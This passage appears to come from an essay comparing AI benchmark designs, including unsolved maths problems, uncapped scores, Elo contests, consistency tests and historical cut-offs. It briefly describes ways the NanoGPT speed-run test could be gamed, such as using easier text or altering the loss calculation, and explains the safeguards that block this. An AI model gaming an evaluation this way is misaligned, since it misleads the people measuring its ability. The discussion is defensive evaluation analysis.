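| Achievements with no ceiling | Reaching the top without further progress | Difficulty is uncertain, and many kinds of work have no clear measure of success |

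Some of these properties conflict with Shieber's principle of transparency. If organisers publish the tasks so that outsiders can check the results, the tasks are no longer new. They could publish each set after retiring it, but until then outsiders would have to trust the organisers or an independent auditor, which Burnell and colleagues recommend.

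## Designs meant to last longer and how they have fared

Test makers have already tried most of these properties, usually one or two at a time. In May 2026 Epoch AI published a recipe by Greg Burnham that helps compare their designs. Burnham noted that the older reasoning benchmarks shared four features: the tasks were text only, an expert could do them in several hours, the answers were easy to grade, and human experts did better than AI. Models had saturated many benchmarks of this kind, so he advised test makers to give up at least one of these features and accept the extra time and cost.

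### Pictures and longer projects

The smallest change is to add pictures. At a team gathering, Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then gave AI models the instruction manual. The models had to identify the step that first used each part. The best model got about 40% right. People can probably finish the task in well under half an hour. Burnham thinks visual reasoning still lags behind reasoning about text but is improving rapidly, so such tests may not stay hard for long.

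Longer tasks can leave models more room to improve. In MirrorCode, a model rebuilds a program without seeing its source code, and the same set-up works whether the program has ten lines or ten million. Tom Adamczewski told Epoch AI that the best models could fairly reliably rebuild all but the hardest programs, which had about 100,000 lines. He guessed that they could rebuild those too with more computing power. Some software projects are about a hundred times as long, so he could keep making the test harder without changing its design.

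But MirrorCode's tasks are unusually well specified. A model can run the original program repeatedly and correct its own version until the outputs match, which is rarely possible in a long project at work. Long tasks alone don't guarantee that a benchmark will last, either. On GraphWalks, which requires models to keep track of a large amount of text, Claude Mythos scored 80%, while earlier models had scored below 40%.

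### New and private questions

LiveBench regularly updates its questions so that models cannot have memorised the newest answers. Private questions offer similar protection as long as they stay private. Neither method stops developers from training models on the same type of task. New questions also do not necessarily separate the best models, as the near-tie at the top of LiveBench showed.

Artificial Analysis uses both methods in its Intelligence Index. In version 5, from October 2026, 60% of the index is based on private test sets or held-out answers. The company added two tests, upgraded three and removed three. The removed tests were GDPval-AA, SciCode (scientific programming) and AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents). OpenAI had released the original GDPval only 13 months earlier.

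When Artificial Analysis upgraded AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that also penalises invented answers, it removed saturated and public questions, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. Models scored 2 points lower on average, with a median drop of 0.6. The small drop suggests that they had not relied heavily on memorised answers, although the corrections may have raised some scores and hidden part of the effect of replacing the old questions.

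The overall ranking changed more. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader in the previous version and 12 points behind in version 5. Practice on public tests may have made open models look closer to the leader than they were. But one of the widest gaps was on HLE-Diamond, which comes from an exam whose makers published 2,500 questions, so keeping questions secret cannot fully explain the change. The new tests are also harder and cover different work, which may have widened the gap.

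Keeping questions private also doesn't control how much is spent answering them. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. That 23-point difference is far larger than the 8-point gap between Opus 5.5 and the best Google model at launch.

### Problems nobody has solved

Epoch AI built FrontierMath: Open Problems from questions that mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to answer, so that a model could not have memorised the answers. The difficulty is that Epoch AI has no known answers to compare with the model's.

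#### How a program checks an unknown answer

Epoch AI chooses problems whose answer is a specific mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. In one problem, the answer is a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows and 668 columns, where any two rows match in exactly half of their positions. A program can quickly check a proposed grid by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. Trying every possible grid would be hopeless, because the number of grids has more than 134,000 digits.

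Each problem has its own checking program, called a verifier. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, some verifiers accept strong numerical evidence instead of a full proof. Once someone solves a problem, Epoch AI retires it, because a later model could have learned the solution. It therefore doesn't report percentage scores for individual models. Instead, it groups the problems into four levels of importance, from "Moderately Interesting" to "Breakthrough".

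A verifier can confirm that an object works, but it can't show that no such object exists. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that its programs could accept. In a set of 50, that would be 5 to 20 problems, so the highest possible score is between 30 and 45. Daniel Litt, a mathematician on the benchmark's editorial board, concludes in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* that nobody will ever know when the benchmark is saturated.

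#### How many have been solved

Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* announced the first success in March 2026, an AI system's solution to a problem from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson. Brian had rated the problem Moderately Interesting. There was a second solution by August, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

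The total since then depends on who gets the credit. In August, Epoch AI provisionally listed the Hadamard matrix problem as solved by AI, after an Anthropic researcher credited three people and Claude. The same week, it credited people with solving a problem in group theory because they could not clearly separate their ideas from the AI's. Epoch AI keeps a log of such decisions for *FrontierMath*. In September it added a third label, "human + AI", and applied it to several problems.

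The log also shows that the test keeps changing. When Epoch AI expanded the set to 50 problems in July, it removed two because their verifiers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. It also removed the problem from Brian and Larson's paper because it decided in hindsight that the problem was not notable enough. That may have been the right decision, but judging a problem's importance after AI has solved it is risky, because solved problems tend to look easier.

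#### Formal proofs and the Erdős problems

The count is clearer for FrontierMath Erdős, which contains 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or studied, all open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked the ones he thought most difficult and interesting. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Unlike a verifier, Lean can check a proof that something does not exist, so a model can still solve a conjecture that turns out to be false.

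At the launch in September, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved two of the 68 problems (3%) and that four other models had solved none. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra brought its total to five.

Astra's 14 successful attempts cost less than $5,400 altogether, but Epoch AI spent more than $220,000 in total, including failed attempts. A company that announced only the successes would make the model look far more reliable and much cheaper to use than it is. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gives this as a reason to fix the list of problems in advance and report every result.

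OpenAI's mass release of mathematical results in October 2026 is a useful comparison because the number of problems attempted is known. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372. Full solutions made up 63% of those results, or about 6% of the problems attempted.

The release also solved many of the 68 Erdős problems at once. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October, within about three months, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of these problems, or 25%, which had previously resisted mathematicians. That total includes results from much larger efforts than the official $300 runs, so it is not directly comparable with Astra's 3%.

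The requirement to write proofs in Lean can also make models look weaker than they are. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, the written proof was 18 pages long. The Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the written version could cite. A model might find the right argument but reach its spending limit before translating it into Lean.

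#### Unsolved problems fall in batches too

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Binder (2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in the titles and abstracts of papers. In the six months to December 2026, AI systems, or people with heavy AI help, resolved 32 of the top 100, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. The usual rate had been about 1% a year.

A problem's age and fame are therefore poor guides to how long AI will take to solve it. AI did not work upwards from the less prominent problems in the top 300, and it resolved five of the top ten. Partial progress is hard to judge from a count of solved problems, because nobody knows in advance which ones are harder for AI.

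Bloom had expected each new model to solve a batch of problems on the Open Problems benchmark, followed by a long quiet period. He reasoned that each new model brings new classes of problem within reach. Litt also predicted a burst, mostly of easier problems, and then a lull. Progress can therefore come in steps even on a test made only of unsolved problems, although each step contributes to mathematics.

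### Scores without a ceiling

Some tests replace the answer key with a quantity that systems can keep improving. ALE-Bench measures how well AI systems write programs for optimisation problems, and AlgoTune measures how much they can speed up numerical software. PostTrainBench asks them to improve other AI models through post-training. Burnham argues that such tests need not end when AI matches people, and that there is no reason to stop at 51.1% on PostTrainBench. However, a percentage score cannot exceed 100%, unlike a speedup, which has no limit in principle.

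*Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) turned an existing contest, the NanoGPT speed run, into a test of this kind. Contestants write programs that train a small language model on eight H100 processors. The winning program is the one that takes the least time to reach a loss of 3.28 on text the model has not trained on.

#### How the speed run works

Here the loss is the average of

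−ln(p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of about 3.8%, as if the model were choosing among 27 equally likely fragments. A program that reaches the target in 172 seconds beats one that takes 175, but a program that stops after 150 seconds with a loss of 3.30 does not count.

A contestant could try to cheat by choosing easier text or changing how the program calculates the loss. Jin and colleagues' software therefore supplies its own text and loss calculation, overriding whatever the contestant wrote. It also prevents changes to the part of the program that hides upcoming text from the model. These precautions rule out even genuine improvements that involve a different way of calculating the loss.

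Between June 2024 and August 2025, contestants cut the record from 45 minutes to 175.2 seconds. Jin and colleagues then had OpenAI's o3 write and revise about 900 programs. The best took 172.68 seconds, mainly because it stored some large tables of numbers at lower precision.

Designers want developers to raise their scores on these tests, because a faster way to train models is useful whoever finds it. Goodhart's law matters less here because the quantity being measured is the goal. Jin and colleagues point out that improvements from the speed run, such as a training method called Muon, often help with other language models.

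Specialisation matters again when people treat the result as a measure of general ability, because a developer could specialise only in making one small model train faster. The choice of unit is also still a problem. Earlier contestants had halved the record almost four times, and o3 added about a fiftieth of another halving. In seconds, though, o3's improvement was larger than the previous one, which was 1.5 seconds. As the easy savings run out, a flattening record may reflect the limits of the hardware more than those of the AI.

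Researchers can still use the test to compare models, but the gaps are small. In shorter runs, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 173.28 seconds, GPT-5 Thinking 174.48 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 174.78. Claude had the fastest program even though it had trouble producing programs that worked.

### Contests between systems

Another way to avoid a fixed maximum is to compare systems with one another, as Elo ratings do in chess. With a lead of d points, the expected share of wins is

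1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d ÷ 400))

so a lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 76% of the time. Artificial Analysis uses Elo ratings for AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led it with 1,812 points when version 5 of the index came out.

Ratings based on head-to-head comparisons have no perfect score for developers to reach, because competitors keep improving. But the ratings are relative, so they might not change at all if every model's chance of producing good work rose equally. Testers need to keep some old models in the comparison to see progress over time, but once new models beat the old ones every time, testers learn little from further wins.

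Burnham is particularly interested in long series of games, such as repeated matches of the card game Magic: The Gathering. People get better at a game by playing it many times, and a series would test whether AI does too. He thinks the evidence suggests it does not, but calls that evidence patchy. A series would also show whether a developer had prepared a model only for the strategies its opponents start with, provided those opponents could adapt.

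### Work that human institutions already judge

Many professions already have ways to judge work that has no simple answer key. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, official judges marked AI solutions by the same rules as the students' work. The problems were new, and mathematicians had refined the marking system over decades. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-medal results, but *AI and Math State of the Art* notes that the official judges marked only DeepMind's solutions. OpenAI arranged its own marking.

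Mathematical Olympiads use new problems, which prevents memorisation, and human judges, who can reject a solution that would fool a simple program. Developers can still train AI on decades of past Olympiads. A gold medal also places AI among the best students but doesn't show how much better than them it might be, and by late 2026 AI was solving problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve.

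A harder version, First Proof, uses problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not published. Adamczewski and Bloom describe its second round, in which 30 expert referees judged 39 submissions from four AI systems without knowing which system had written each one. At least one system earned a passing grade on 7 of the 10 problems. The referees also considered originality and clarity, and could ask for revisions as they would with a journal article.

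Such judgments are closer to what a profession values, but they are slow and subjective, and experts have to repeat the work for every new system. Burnham suggests using other institutions in the same way, such as law reviews, short-story contests and best-paper awards at research conferences. An award would be good evidence that AI could do that kind of work well at least once, but the judges would also have to see the failures to learn how often it succeeds.

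### Getting easy questions right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark that measures how consistently models answer questions that most people find easy. Most tests of frontier models instead try to find the hardest thing they can do. In one question, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and must count those at the front that have no steam rising from them.

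Requiring consistency changes what a score means. Suppose two models each answer 97% of questions correctly on a single attempt. Model A has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly, while Model B always gets the same 97% of questions right and the rest wrong.

| | Right on one attempt | Right at least once in four attempts | Right on all four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 97% | nearly 100% | 89% |
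| Model B | 97% | 97% | 97% |

An ordinary score cannot distinguish model A from model B. A does better on a test that allows several attempts, and B does better on one that requires success every time. Someone who wants to automate a task without checking the results would prefer B, because its failures are predictable.

The exam has 544 text and image questions in families of four. Each family has an original question and three close variants, which makes it harder to pass by recognising a particular wording. The strictest score requires success across repeated attempts and variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt but averaged 85.8% on this score. On the equivalent score that allows several attempts, all five reached 100%. Their results look more like Model A's than Model B's.

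In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has the top score, 92.4%. The exam came out only in November 2026, but it already leaves the best models little room to improve. Its makers had filtered the original questions in May and June, keeping only those that at least one of five older models had answered wrongly in four attempts. By the launch, newer models had already overcome many of those weaknesses.

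Consistency also does not prevent targeted training. About 73% of the wrong answers came from questions about visual perception, where longer reasoning helped much less than with text. A developer could gain most of the remaining marks by improving vision alone. Google is already looking for replacements. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that it is offering $50,000 in prizes for new simple tasks that frontier models get wrong.

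People disagree about how much such mistakes matter. Kelly and colleagues argue that people can't safely use a model for automated or critical work unless they are confident it will succeed every time. Burnham suspects that simple slips have limited practical importance, because models doing longer tasks may correct them. Researchers could test this by including easy questions in long projects and counting how many mistakes remain at the end.

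### Models that know only the past

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model only on material from before about 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. The model could not have read the theory or practised on modern explanations of it, so success would be strong evidence of original thought.

This problem has a known answer that researchers can check a model's work against, unlike an unsolved problem. In 1911 Einstein calculated that the Sun's gravity would bend passing starlight by about 0.83 arcseconds. His finished theory, general relativity, gives about 1.75. It also explains a discrepancy of about 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers already knew about. A model that reached 0.83 would have matched Einstein's 1911 result, while one that found the right values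 for both the starlight and Mercury would have gone much further.

The practical problems are serious. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train today's models, so a model might fail because of too little training data rather than inability. Researchers could check for this by first testing the model on physics that was well known at the time. Later material can also get into the training data through modern editions or wrongly dated documents. The people asking the questions also know the answer, so even suggesting that the model think about curved space would give away part of it.

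One discovery is also a very small sample. A fairer test would use many discoveries and train a separate model for each cut-off date, which would be expensive. FrontierMath Erdős uses a milder version of the idea that needs no special training. Its problems were open in August 2026, so a model whose training data ends before then cannot have learned the solutions. For later models, Epoch AI can leave out problems solved before each model's cut-off date, but the comparison becomes less informative as fewer problems remain.

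### What each design can say about general capability

Burnham's recipe helps to explain why some of these designs mainly make scores more trustworthy, while others may also make a test last longer.

| Design | Features of the old recipe that it gives up | What a high score would support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or private questions | None necessarily | The model did not simply recall the answers | Whether it had practised the same type of task |
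| Unsolved problems | Human superiority | The model can add to knowledge in that field | Whether it can do work that a program cannot check |
| Scores without a ceiling | Human superiority | The model can improve something useful | Whether the skill helps with anything else |
| Contests between systems | Human superiority, and sometimes short tasks | The model is better than its current rivals | How much the whole field has improved |
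| Human judges | Easy grading | The work meets a profession's standards | How the model would do outside that profession |
| Repeated easy questions | Text only, in the case of Humanity's First Exam | The model is reliable at simple tasks | Whether it can do difficult ones |
| A historical cut-off | Easy grading and short tasks | The model can make a major discovery from older knowledge | Whether it could make discoveries in other fields |

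Tests with new and private questions can keep all four of the old features. If Burnham is right that models have outgrown this format, such tests will give more trustworthy scores but may not last much longer than older ones. Unsolved problems do more to rule out memorisation, but they come mostly from mathematics, where developers have also invested heavily in training. Still, AI has succeeded on more than one style of unsolved problem. Binder found that explicit counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of those people had solved over the previous decade.

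The best evidence of general capability would be one model improving on several very different test designs at once. OpenAI's Astra models offer a hint of this. GPT-6 Astra was the only model to solve any Erdős problems in Epoch AI's first official runs, and a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, led on Humanity's First Exam. The two tests have little in common, since one involves finding proofs and the other involves tasks like counting steaming mugs. But the results come from two versions of the model, and a company with enough money could have trained for both kinds of task.

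The Intelligence Index suggests a less unified picture. In October 2026, six models each led at least one of its nine tests, and Opus 5.5 had the highest overall score but led only three. There could still be a common cause, since the best models are so close that noise could hide small differences in general ability. But the choice of tests matters, because a different selection could have put another model first.
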